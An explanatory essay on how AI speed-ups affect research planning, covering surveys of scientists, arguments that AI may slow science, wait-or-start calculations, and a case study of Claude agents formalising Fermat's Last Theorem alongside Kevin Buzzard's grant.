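The price of any given job should fall quickly, however. Suppose extracting data from old patient records would cost a team $10,000 in 2027. If running a model of a given ability gets ten times more efficient each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, and prices fall at the same rate, the same job would cost $1,000 in 2028 and $100 in 2029. If prices fell only threefold a year, it would cost about $1,100 in 2029.

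Both trends can hold at once because researchers move to stronger models and bigger jobs as soon as the old ones become cheap. A planner should budget for falling prices when the plan fixes the size and difficulty of the work, such as reading a set number of records. For open-ended work, where the team will always want the best model, it is safer to budget a fixed yearly sum.

### What scientists report

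Outside AI companies, most evidence on speed comes from asking scientists. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most put the time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, saving seven hours is a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

Scientists who use ChatGPT reported larger gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to whom OpenAI gave free access. Respondents to a separate survey of 251 scientists said they finished research tasks nearly twice as fast. They estimated that without AI, programming would take almost three times as long and coming up with ideas twice as long, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. About 45% said they had to spend time checking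 or correcting the answers.

The two surveys are easier to reconcile than they look. If scientists use AI for work that would otherwise take 14 hours a week and finish it in seven, those tasks go twice as fast, but the whole week's work goes only 1.2 times as fast. The ChatGPT users are also a favourable sample, since they applied for the programme. People in both surveys estimated how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to do accurately.

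These self-reports give a more cautious estimate for the 60-month project than the planner's. If design is twice as fast, code and analysis are three times as fast, and experiments and review are unchanged, the project takes 42 months, a speed-up of 1.4.

How much AI speeds up a project depends on which stages scientists use it for, as well as how fast it is. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, researchers spend 28.6% of their working time collecting data, but data collection accounts for only 11.5% of sessions with the Claude chatbot. Writing takes 16% of their time and accounts for 32% of the sessions. If AI instantly did all the work except data collection, the average researcher's work would go at most 3.5 times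 faster.

Anthropic's economists also calculated how much research output could grow in each field. In statistics and computer science, it would roughly double with today's AI and could grow 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every stage that involves no physical work, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. By the stage formula, a fifteenfold gain is possible only if less than 7% of the work stays at its old speed, which is plausible for a statistician but impossible for most laboratories. The economists present these figures as scenarios based on their assumptions, not as forecasts that a planner should put in a schedule.

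### Could AI slow science as a whole?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI could slow science even while it helps individual scientists. They note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed flat or fell. In 1970, for example, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only half were.

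One explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers. When more are published, they turn to work that is already well known, and new ideas are less likely to be read. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, which is easier to measure than progress. If this is right, science is limited by how much scientists can read and absorb, and tools that write papers faster only add to what is left unread. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth.

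They also expect AI to add errors. Mistakes in using older machine-learning methods had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, and a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found no tool fit for clinical use. They also worry that accurate predictions can keep a wrong theory in use by removing the pressure to find out why it fails.

Hao and colleagues (2026), writing in *Nature*, provide the largest body of evidence for part of this argument, an analysis of 41 million natural science papers. As Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Ambitious and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools earlier, so the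 threefold difference does not mean that AI tripled anyone's output. Counts of papers and topics also don't show whether the results were true or important. Researchers might concentrate on fewer topics because those topics are fashionable or because they are the right ones to study.

Even AI that worked perfectly could change what scientists choose to do. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model that biologists use to study when foraging animals leave one patch of food for the next. In the research version, a researcher spends a fixed time on discovery, learns how valuable the project is, and then either drops it or develops it. Development takes some required work, such as figures and formatting, plus as much optional refinement as the researcher likes. Refinement has diminishing returns, and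 the researcher tries to gain as much value per month as possible, so they stop refining when they would gain more by spending another month on new projects.

Time becomes more valuable when AI makes any of this faster, and the effect depends on which part AI speeds up:

- If discovery gets faster, researchers become pickier about which projects they develop, and they refine those projects less.
- If the required work gets faster, they publish weaker projects that they would once have dropped, and again refine each one less.
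- If refinement itself gets faster, they refine each project more thoroughly.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Every project has the same potential value and needs three months of discovery and one month of required work. The first month of refinement captures 63% of that value, and each further month captures 63% of what is left. The researcher chooses the refinement time that gives the most value per year, measured as the equivalent number of fully developed projects.

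| | Months of refinement | Share of potential value reached | Projects a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.9 | 86% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Discovery and required work four times faster | 1.1 | 68% | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Refinement four times faster | 0.7 | 95% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

When AI speeds up both discovery and required work, each project gets worse, but the researcher still produces more than twice as much value. This is why Duede and colleagues conclude that scientists will do more work, less well. Total value rises in the table partly because the calculation leaves out the work of reading the extra papers. Duede and colleagues treat time as the only scarce resource and hold institutions fixed, though they note that rising submissions are already straining peer review. If the calculation included a limit on how much readers can absorb, the second row could easily be worse for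 science than the first.

If AI frees half a year on a planned project, the team will tend to start something new. A planner who wants that time to go into replication or further tests should write them into the plan as deliverables.

Others expect the narrowing to be temporary. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models AI as a tool that fills gaps between known results. If doctors know what a drug does at 10 mg and 50 mg, AI can predict its effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg. In the model, scientists want people to use their discoveries, so their choice of questions depends on how large a gap AI can bridge. If it can bridge only small gaps, they ignore it. If it can bridge moderate gaps, they stay closer to what they already know so that AI can fill in the rest. If it can bridge large gaps, they ask more distant questions than they would without it. Nobody knows which of these ranges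 current AI falls into, and the model does not cover AI that can reason beyond known results.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is to agree that checking and reading are the bottleneck and use AI to speed them up. AI can rerun a paper's analysis or search its code for errors, and in mathematics a computer can check formalised proofs. That is one reason mathematics has moved so quickly since their essay, with AI solving a famous open problem in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such tools and do not think a slowdown is inevitable. The reply is much weaker in fields where checking a claim means running another experiment.

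For a single project, the argument matters mainly at the review stage. A journal that receives twice as many papers may take longer to review each one, so a planner should consider a speed-up factor below 1 for review. At 0.75, the six months of review in the 60-month project become eight.

### A table for the planner's own stages

The table below shows the 60-month project under the three speeds of AI progress from the previous section. To adapt it, a planner can substitute their own stages, lengths and speed-ups, then divide each length by its speed-up. The best evidence for a speed-up is the team's own trials, followed by records of how long the stage took last time. A planner can use a published success rate instead of either, after allowing for checking.

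| Stage | Months now | What sets its length | Stall | Steady | Very fast | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | People's time to read and think | 2× = 6 | 4× = 3 | 10× = 1.2 | Give an agent the design problem from a finished project |
| Code and analysis | 18 | People's time to write and check | 3× = 6 | 10× = 1.8 | 30× = 0.6 | Time five real tasks, with checking and corrections |
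| Experiment | 24 | Equipment, materials, living things | 1× = 24 | 1.2× = 20 | 1.5× = 16 | Count how many past experiments a better design would have avoided |
| Review | 6 | Referees and committees | 1× = 6 | 1× = 6 | 0.75× = 8 | Ask journals and committees for their current waiting times |
| Total | 60 | | 42 | 30.8 | 25.8 | |

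## Deciding whether to start now or wait

All three estimates for the 60-month project assume the team starts now. A team that expects much better tools in two years might finish sooner, or more cheaply, by waiting. A wait calculation compares starting now with starting later using better tools. The idea comes from the study of interstellar travel.

### Kennedy's journey to Barnard's Star

Kennedy (2006) asked in *Interstellar Travel* when people should leave for Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to the blog Centauri Dreams, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second, roughly ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe at Pluto. A faster ship that left later would almost certainly overtake one travelling at that speed.

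If the speed of the best ship doubled every 100 years, a crew that waited 690 years could make the trip in 100 and arrive 790 years from now. According to Kennedy, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), the crew would arrive soonest by leaving about 635 years from now. The trip would then take 145 years, and the crew would arrive 780 years from now.

People who always expect a faster ship to overtake them may never leave, a danger Kennedy called the "incentive trap." Under steady growth, however, there is a best departure date. Ships that leave later are faster, but not by enough to make up for the extra wait. The postulate in *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) that a later probe will always arrive sooner is therefore wrong in that case.

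The best launch date depends heavily on the growth rate. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that top speeds doubled about every 15 years from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, and ignoring relativity, the best wait before leaving for Barnard's Star falls from 635 years to about 140.

### The same calculation for computers

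In December 1999, University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues applied this reasoning to computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound. The astronomers assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a form of Moore's law, and that a group buys one computer and uses it until the job is done.

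Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the group waits s months, the new computer will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job will end after:

finish time = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The formula is simpler if t_c stands for 18 / ln 2 (about 26 months), the time in which computers become e (about 2.7) times faster.

finish time = s + N × e^(−s/t_c)

Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term. It also shortens the job by about 1/t_c of its length, or roughly 4%. While the job is longer than 26 months, 4% of it is more than a month, so waiting pays. Once new computers can do the job in exactly 26 months, the gain and the loss are equal and the group should start. Setting the derivative of the finish time to zero gives the same answer:

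best wait = t_c × ln(N / t_c)

finish time = t_c × (1 + ln(N / t_c))

If N is below 26 months, the logarithm is negative, so the group should start at once. For longer jobs, the gain from waiting is small at first and then grows quickly.

| Job length on today's computer | Best wait | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 41.2 months | 12 | 38 | 3 |
| 60 months | 21.8 | 47.7 | 12.3 |
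| 120 months | 39.8 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

Gottbrath and colleagues chose the 41.2-month job as their example because it lets the group take exactly a year off and still finish early. For other rates of progress, waiting helps only with jobs longer than 1.44 times the doubling time. If tools double in speed every year, that threshold is 17.3 months.

In *Simulations*, a guide to the pitfalls of computer simulation, Frenkel (2012) described the same problem as a race between two groups. One buys the fastest computer available and starts at once, while the other waits for a better one. If the calculation would take five years on today's machine, the second group should start 1.8 years later and will finish a year before the first. Frenkel concluded that nobody should buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. He also warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at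 some point, and called it "somewhat unrealistic" to assume that the first group never upgrades.

### Frozen tools

Some projects must finish with the tools they began with. A starship is one, because the voyagers' technology stays the same once they leave (Kennedy 2013). Research with AI is much less constrained, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Ethan Mollick's essay *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing). When a new model comes out, a project already under way can switch to it and keep its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem.

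Suppose a team always uses the best tools available. After t months it works e^(t/t_c) times as fast as it did on the first day. Adding up its work from the start to month T gives t_c × (e^(T/t_c) − 1), and the project ends when this total reaches N:

finish time = t_c × ln(1 + N / t_c)

A team that starts now and keeps upgrading its tools always finishes sooner than a team that freezes its tools when it starts, even if the second team picks the best time to start. By the time a later team begins, the upgrading team has already done a lot of work, and from then on it works at least as fast.

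The table shows a project with 60 months of work at today's speed, all of it compressible, with tools that double in speed every year.

| Strategy | Finish (months from now) | Months spent working |
|---|---|---|
| Start now with frozen tools | 60 | 60 |
| Wait 21.5 months, then start with frozen tools | 38.8 | 17.3 |
| Start now and switch tools once a year | 30 | 30 |
| Start now and always use the best tools | 25.9 | 25.9 |
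| Wait 12 months, then always use the best tools | 29.4 | 17.4 |

When the waiting team starts in month 21.5, the team that upgrades throughout has done almost 43 of the 60 months of work. Even a team that upgrades only once a year and loses a month to each switch would finish in 31.5 months, well ahead of the team that waited. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) likewise suggests that it may be worth starting an ambitious project now in the hope that better agents will finish it.

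Most projects fall between the two extremes. A team can change the model that reads its records, but may be unable to change a measuring instrument halfway through a series or software that a regulator has approved. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses a two-period model to study a company facing this problem. In the model, a company that installs an AI system now captures only part of the improvement that comes later. In one example, the best available AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good. Installing now loses money if the installed system captures 20% of that gain, and is the best choice if it captures 80%. Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and the numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

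The wait calculation has a similar threshold. Suppose that after it starts, a project captures a share u of the growth in speed. With tools that double in speed every year, a project that captured half of the growth would become 1.4 times as fast each year. Waiting then gives an earlier finish only if:

N > t_c / (1 − u)

For the 60-month project, waiting helps only if the team captures less than about 71% of the growth. If it captures half, its best wait is 9.5 months, which would end the project only about five weeks earlier. So waiting is a poor way to finish sooner unless a project's tools are almost completely frozen.

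### Waiting to save money

Waiting can still save money. Starting the 60-month project at once and upgrading throughout takes 25.9 months of work. Starting a year later cuts the work to 17.4 months and delays the result by only 3.5 months. A funder with other uses for the staff may prefer the later start.

To find the best delay, the planner needs today's cost, C, how fast the cost is falling, and v, the value of having the result for a year. Suppose the team waits s years and then does the job quickly. The total to minimise is the cost of the job plus the value lost by not having the result during the wait:

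total = C × e^(−s/t_c) + v × s

Here t_c is the time the cost takes to halve, divided by ln 2. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

best delay = t_c × ln(C / (v × t_c))

Suppose a job costs £1 million today, its cost halves every year, and its result is worth £200,000 a year. Then t_c, the time it takes the cost to fall by a factor of e, is 1.44 years, and the best delay is about 1.8 years. By then the job costs about £289,000, and waiting has lost about £359,000 in value. The total is roughly £647,000, compared with £1 million for starting today.

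The team should wait as long as another month's delay saves more money than having the result a month earlier is worth. If costs halve every year, the cost of this £1 million job initially falls at a rate of about £693,000 a year, so the team should start at once if the result is worth more than that per year. The table gives the best delay for the same job under other assumptions.

| Value of the result | Cost halves every 6 months | Cost halves every year | Cost halves every 2 years |
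|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 a year | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| £200,000 a year | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| £500,000 a year | 0.7 years | 0.5 years | Start now |

Faster progress can mean a shorter wait, because when costs fall very quickly, most of the saving arrives early and there is little reason to wait for the rest.

### What these formulas leave out

The formulas assume that the planner knows how fast tools will improve. A planner who doesn't know can weight the three speeds of progress, for example using the earlier weights of 15% for a stall, 50% for steady progress and 35% for very fast progress. Suppose the cost of the £1 million job stays the same in a stall, halves every year with steady progress and falls tenfold a year with very fast progress. The delay with the lowest expected total cost is then about 1.2 years. This is shorter than the 1.8 years for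 steady progress alone because waiting saves nothing in a stall, and the savings come sooner with very fast progress. The planner can also repeat the calculation every six months and start early if costs have stopped falling.

The calculation also assumes that all of the work is compressible. If 24 of the 60 months are fixed-duration work and the project keeps the tools it starts with, the best wait falls from 21.5 months to 12.7, and the time saved falls from 21 months to six. The case for waiting nearly disappears in the kidney study, because its analysis comes at the end and will use whatever tools exist by then, while each month of delay at the start delays the patients' visits by a month. This is one reason to do fixed-duration work first.

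Waiting also usually has drawbacks. If keeping a laboratory's team together during the delay costs £150,000 a year, the best delay for the £1 million job falls from 1.8 years to one. A rival may overtake the project in the meantime. The value of getting a result a year earlier can also change over time, as it does with emissions cuts, where damage builds up during the delay.

Finally, the formulas assume that a team learns nothing by starting. When people apply the wait calculation to AI, they disagree mainly about this assumption.

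### The case for delaying engineering-heavy research

*You should delay engineering heavy research*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, applied the wait calculation to AI safety research. It argued that many projects should stay as written outlines until an AI agent could build them, because AI was cutting the time needed to write research code much faster than the time needed to come up with ideas. The author resolved not to start any large project without a clear reason to do it that year.

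Under the post's rule of thumb, a researcher assumes that coding time will halve every year and, before starting a project, writes down why it must happen now instead of in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. The rule suits people who have more ideas than time, because they lose little by postponing one project while they work on another.

To test the idea, the author went through five papers from 2024 and asked whether each had come at the right time.

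| Paper | Timing | Author's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A method for extracting part of a commercial language model | Right | Security flaws need quick publication |
| A survey of open problems in AI safety | Right | Other researchers use it as a reference |
| A dataset from a contest in attacking and defending language models | Too early | The contest platform took a lot of work, and the models it tested soon became outdated |
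| A method for controlling when a language model refuses requests | Right | Other groups built on it |
| Tests of whether AI forecasters contradict themselves | Too early | It took a lot of engineering, and AI forecasters were not yet good enough for it to be much use |

The author concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, although the list shows only two out of five. Both required a lot of engineering, which fits the argument. But this is one person's judgement of their own work, made within about a year. Another group independently published much of the extraction result a week after the author's team, so if the team had waited, the other group would have published first.

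The rule of thumb now seems to overestimate how quickly coding is speeding up for most scientists. It implied that by the start of 2027 coding would take about a quarter of the time it took at the start of 2025. The scientists in the ChatGPT survey reported a smaller gain in programming, even compared with using no AI. A planner in an ordinary university department might instead assume that coding time halves every two years, which means a job must be longer before waiting to start finishes it sooner.

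### Learning by starting early

When Mollick wrote his essay, GPT-4 was the best model available, and AI could already do much of what two of his projects were built to do. He had worked with the game designer Justin Gary on a game that led teams through coming up with new ideas. It worked well, and they were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 turned out to be better at the task than most people. Mollick used GPT-4 to build a tool that produced a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. He had also spent much of a decade helping to build software for business simulations, and prompts could soon do much of what that software did. He wrote that both teams could have waited.

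But Mollick also thinks he could not have got AI to help him build games without having spent years building them himself. In the One Useful Thing essay, he calls the loss of such experience a learning trap. People who put off a task because AI will do it later never learn to do it, so they cannot direct or judge the AI when it arrives. He uses "incentive trap" more loosely than Kennedy does, to mean the risk that people put everything off in the hope that AI will do it one day, and miss the enjoyment of the work.

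The learning trap is a reason to do some of the work now, though not necessarily all of it. Mollick suggests that people who ignore the wait calculation in order to learn should run the project as a series of experiments.

Early work also helps the team decide whether to carry on. In Oxymoronical's *Can't you do this faster with AI?* (2026), a Mozilla engineer explains that he cannot estimate how much AI will speed up a project until he has spent a reasonable amount of time trying it. This means that a team deciding whether to wait needs an estimate it can get only by starting.

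Such information can be worth a lot. Suppose the team with the £1 million job thinks the result is equally likely to be worth £50,000 or £750,000 a year. If it plans for the average of £400,000, it will wait about ten months, and its expected total of cost and lost value is £894,000. If a quick pilot showed which value was right, the team would start at once for the higher value and wait almost four years for the lower one. Its expected total would then fall to £631,000, so the pilot is worth running if it costs less than the difference, £263,000.

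Tewari reaches a related result for companies. A pilot is better than waiting when its lessons are worth more than it costs, counting only lessons that will still apply to the next generation of models. A demonstration built around one model's quirks therefore teaches very little that counts. A team gains more by finding out whether it can legally use the data, how to tell a good output from a bad one, and which cases need human judgement. Uncertainty about progress makes such pilots more valuable, because the company can build on the pilot if models improve greatly and drop the project if progress is disappointing.

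*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post about AI safety by Vladimir Nesov, gives another reason to start early. Nesov argues that research that would take decades is worth starting even if powerful AI might arrive within a few years, because unfinished work can help direct future AI systems. Researchers who have clarified a problem, even without solving it, can give a capable AI much better instructions. Otherwise, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising.

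One commenter guessed that expecting AI to arrive soon still makes long-term research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from more urgent work. The same commenter added that a mistaken theory could mislead later AI systems. Another asked who would continue the work, since the companies with the most computing power might not be interested. Others answered that researchers outside those companies could continue it using publicly available models.

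The objection about urgency is strong when a team has urgent work, but most research teams have less at stake than people who fear a catastrophe within a few years. For most teams, the main lesson of Nesov's argument is to produce things that will help whoever continues the work, human or AI, such as a clear statement of the problem, a list of approaches that failed and a test for a correct answer. These take little effort to write. A half-written program is much less useful, because an AI may soon be able to write it from scratch.

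One commenter pointed out that much research on ageing consists of collecting data about very slow processes. Collecting more of these data now will give AI more to work with later.

### Does AI add to human work or multiply it?

Whether early learning is worthwhile depends partly on how human and AI work combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described two possibilities in a 2025 post on AI safety, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

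In the additive model, a problem needs a certain amount of research, and it does not matter who does it:

total research = human work + AI work

In the multiplicative model, people mainly supervise, direct and judge the work of AI systems, so the value of the AI's output depends on how well they understand the subject:

total research = human understanding × AI work

Suppose a team could do 10 units of research this year, and AI will do 1,000 units in 2030. In the additive model, working now increases the total by 1%, and the team might as well wait. In the multiplicative model, if this year's work improves the team's understanding by 20%, it adds 200 units in 2030. The additive model is the general formula from the previous section with ρ = 1, and the multiplicative model is the same formula with ρ = 0.

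The additive model suits work that anyone can check, such as typing up ledgers or writing a program to pass a fixed set of tests. The multiplicative model suits choosing questions and interpreting results. For example, the microbiologist José Penadés could judge Co-Scientist's answers only because his laboratory had done its own experiments. One commenter on the post finds AI useful mostly for questions they can almost answer themselves, because only then can they spot a wrong answer.

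The multiplicative model may hold only for a while. Another commenter doubted that human supervision would limit research for long, and thought people would do better to develop general methods for checking AI, which would help with every problem. If that is right, a planner should be wary of spending years on expertise that is useful only for supervising AI. A rough test is to give the AI's output on a finished project to someone outside the field. If they can tell whether it is right, the additive model fits and the team gives up little expertise by waiting.

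In 2014, Ord considered when to do research on preventing human extinction and found reasons both to start early and to wait. It is hard to see far ahead, which favours doing detailed work later. But work that sets the direction of a field, improves researchers' skills or brings in new people is worth more when done early, because later work benefits from it.

### A checklist

Few projects belong entirely on one side, so it is best to go through this list separately for each stage.

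Reasons to start now:

- The stage has a fixed duration, so better tools will not shorten it.
- The team can switch to better tools partway through, and it wants the result as soon as possible.
- A year of having the result is worth more than about 70% of what the work costs today. This figure assumes that the cost halves every year, and it drops to about 35% if the cost halves every two years.
- Other people's work depends on the result, or someone has to make a decision with it by a certain date.
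- The opportunity will pass, as it does for a security flaw that attackers could find or a study of AI systems that governments are debating now.
- A small pilot could show that the project is not worth doing, or that it is much more urgent than the team thought.
- The team will need the experience to direct AI or judge its results.

Reasons to wait:

- The work is almost all compressible, the team cannot change its tools after starting, and the job would take longer than 1.44 times the period in which the tools double in speed.
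- Nobody will use the result before a later, faster project could deliver it.
- The team has other useful work to do in the meantime.
- The findings would soon be out of date, as with tests of a particular AI model.
- The team can write the outline and the tests now and leave the expensive building work until later.

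## Judging what is left when AI overtakes a project

Another group may overtake a team that starts now. If that happens, the team and its funder have to decide which remaining work is still worth paying for.

### Why money already spent doesn't count

Suppose a funder has spent £600,000 on a project that needs another £400,000 to finish. After a rival's announcement, the finished project would be worth only £250,000. The funder should stop, because continuing means paying £400,000 for something worth £250,000. The £600,000 makes no difference to the decision, since it is gone either way. Continuing because of the money already spent would be the sunk cost fallacy.

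What the earlier money bought does matter. If the £600,000 paid for data that lets the team finish for £100,000, the team should finish, even though nobody would start the same project now.

A project's remaining cost should include only what stopping would save. If a university has to pay a researcher until the end of a contract, stopping would free the researcher's time but not save the salary, so the estimate should replace the salary with the value of the other useful work they could do.

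### Four ways planned work loses value

**The result already exists.** An existing result can replace the planned one only if the intended users can get it in a form that suits them and have good reason to believe it, so an announcement is not enough. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security firm used a bug in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to get a tiny fake proof marked as correct. The trick depended on an extra assumption, which was revealed by a standard Lean command that lists a proof's assumptions.

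**The method is overpriced.** The goal is still worth reaching, but there is now a much cheaper way to reach it. The choice depends on what the remaining work would cost each way, including the cost of switching and of checking the new method's output. Suppose the archive from the first section still has 20,000 pages of ledgers to type up at $2 a page, or $40,000 in all. Software would cost $4,000 to set up and 45 cents a page to run and check, or $13,000 in all, so the archive should switch. With fewer than about 2,600 pages left, finishing the typing would be cheaper.

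**The question no longer matters.** The planner can test this by listing the possible answers and what someone would do differently after each one. If the archive had also planned to study which training course makes typists most accurate, that study would no longer be useful once the archive stopped employing typists, even if nobody had answered the question.

**The output will be replaced soon after delivery.** The planner compares the remaining cost with the output's value over the time people will use it. If a database costs £60,000 to finish and is worth £10,000 a month to its users, it needs to last more than six months to be worth finishing. If the team thinks a better database is equally likely to appear 3 or 18 months after delivery, the expected life is 10.5 months, so finishing is worthwhile.

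According to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*, several AI companies announced numerically stronger results days after a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers. A plan that promised only the best numerical result would have lost most of its value that week, though the ideas in a proof can stay useful after someone improves on the result.

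### How Claude overtook the Fermat project

Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of this claim, known as Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1995. The proof was 129 pages long, and Wiles had needed a year to repair a gap that a reviewer found in an earlier version.

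Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led the effort to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, gave him £1 million over five years, and Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem* gives September 2029 as the end of the grant. Even so, he promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Lean would check the newer mathematics and assume the older results.

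Past projects supported this assumption about speed. Thomas Hales and his collaborators took from 2003 to 2014 to formalise a proof about the densest way to stack spheres (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). A more recent project took about eighteen months to formalise a single modern theorem by Peter Scholze.

On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work on the whole theorem, and the agents finished on 17 August. Anthropic reports that they wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Mathlib, the shared mathematics library that Lean users have built over years. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and occasionally told the agents what to do first.

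Even the AI agents overestimated how long their work would take. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major part, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and that they finished it that evening.

The result passes the test for existence. Buzzard compiled the code himself and used a tool to confirm that it proves the right theorem. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

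### What failed in earlier runs

Anthropic's first attempts did not work. The agents made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents lost track of which theorems depended on which and duplicated one another's work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

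The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built by Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and leads a group at Columbia, with several collaborators. According to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the platform solves a problem that arises when many agents edit the same files, as they do in an ordinary Lean project. When one agent changes a proof, Lean has to recheck everything built on it, and the changes wait in a single queue, so adding agents mostly makes the queue longer.

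Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and nobody can alter a statement after publication. An agent facing a hard theorem can break it into smaller ones, prove that the hard one follows from them, and leave the smaller ones for other agents. Later work depends only on what a theorem states, so nobody has to wait for its proof or redo anything when the proof changes. The platform also maps which theorems depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next. It keeps a plain-language description of each theorem so they can find and reuse it.

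People still have to check that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement. In one audit that Chen and colleagues cite, only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the main goal, its definitions and a few milestones before the agents start. The agents can add any number of intermediate theorems, because a badly worded one may be useless but cannot make Lean accept a false proof of the goal.

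The successful run used new software for managing the agents as well as the platform, and Anthropic does not say whether the earlier attempts used the same model. Its account therefore does not go as far as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, which concludes that only the platform changed between failure and success. Still, better organisation clearly helped a great deal, so a planner who watches only for new models could miss a large jump in speed. Anthropic researchers also used the platform on a small scale, with three personal Claude subscriptions, to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a well-known result about sums of three primes, in three days.

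### What the run took from earlier human work

The 11 days do not include the years of work by other people that the agents relied on. The agents built on Mathlib and followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor had written up in 1995. The opening steps follow the blueprint, or detailed written plan of the proof, from Buzzard's project. The agents also adapted 106 files from his project and from flt-regular, other mathematicians' formalisation of the theorem for certain exponents.

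Buzzard notes that Claude's argument works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards, so completing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also required flt-regular, an older formalisation that covers the smaller odd primes.

So EPSRC's money helped produce the proof that overtook EPSRC's project. It is hard to say how much it helped, because 106 files are a tiny part of the total and the agents wrote nearly all the rest. Mathlib probably mattered far more, since without it the agents would have had to begin with undergraduate algebra.

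### Going through the grant promise by promise

In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard called it naive to think he had no work left, and listed what he had promised EPSRC.

| What Buzzard promised | State after Claude's proof | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s | Exceeded, since Claude proved all of it | Formalising the modern version of the proof, if anyone needs it |
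| Add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib | Under way | Most of the reviewing, and writing code that Mathlib will accept |
| Create an interactive document that lets people explore the modern proof | Not done | Nearly all of it |

The first promise lost its value to anyone who wants only a checked proof of the theorem, because Claude's already exists. But Claude followed the route of the 1990s, while Buzzard's team was formalising a modern one, so people who want to build on the modern methods still need them formalised.

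Buzzard also says mathematicians learned essentially nothing from the new proof about whether the theorem is true. He was already 99.9% sure, and most number theorists were completely sure. His grant was therefore never mainly meant to make them more certain, which is why so much of it survived.

Part of the labour planned for the Mathlib work is no longer needed, because AI can now write much of the code. Reviewing has not sped up in the same way. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has about 3,000 proposed contributions open, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. The library does not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because so much of it is poor. Anthropic says its 13 million lines of code are not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. If Buzzard's team used agents to write ten times as many contributions, the queue would mainly get longer,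 so the time saved on writing would be better spent on reviewing.

The interactive document is the part of the project most likely to be replaced soon after delivery. Buzzard guesses that Anthropic won't write one, and Anthropic's walk-through covers the older proof. But another group or an AI model could produce a good account of the modern proof before 2029. The team could reduce this risk by publishing the document in parts, starting with the chapters that other mathematicians are waiting for.

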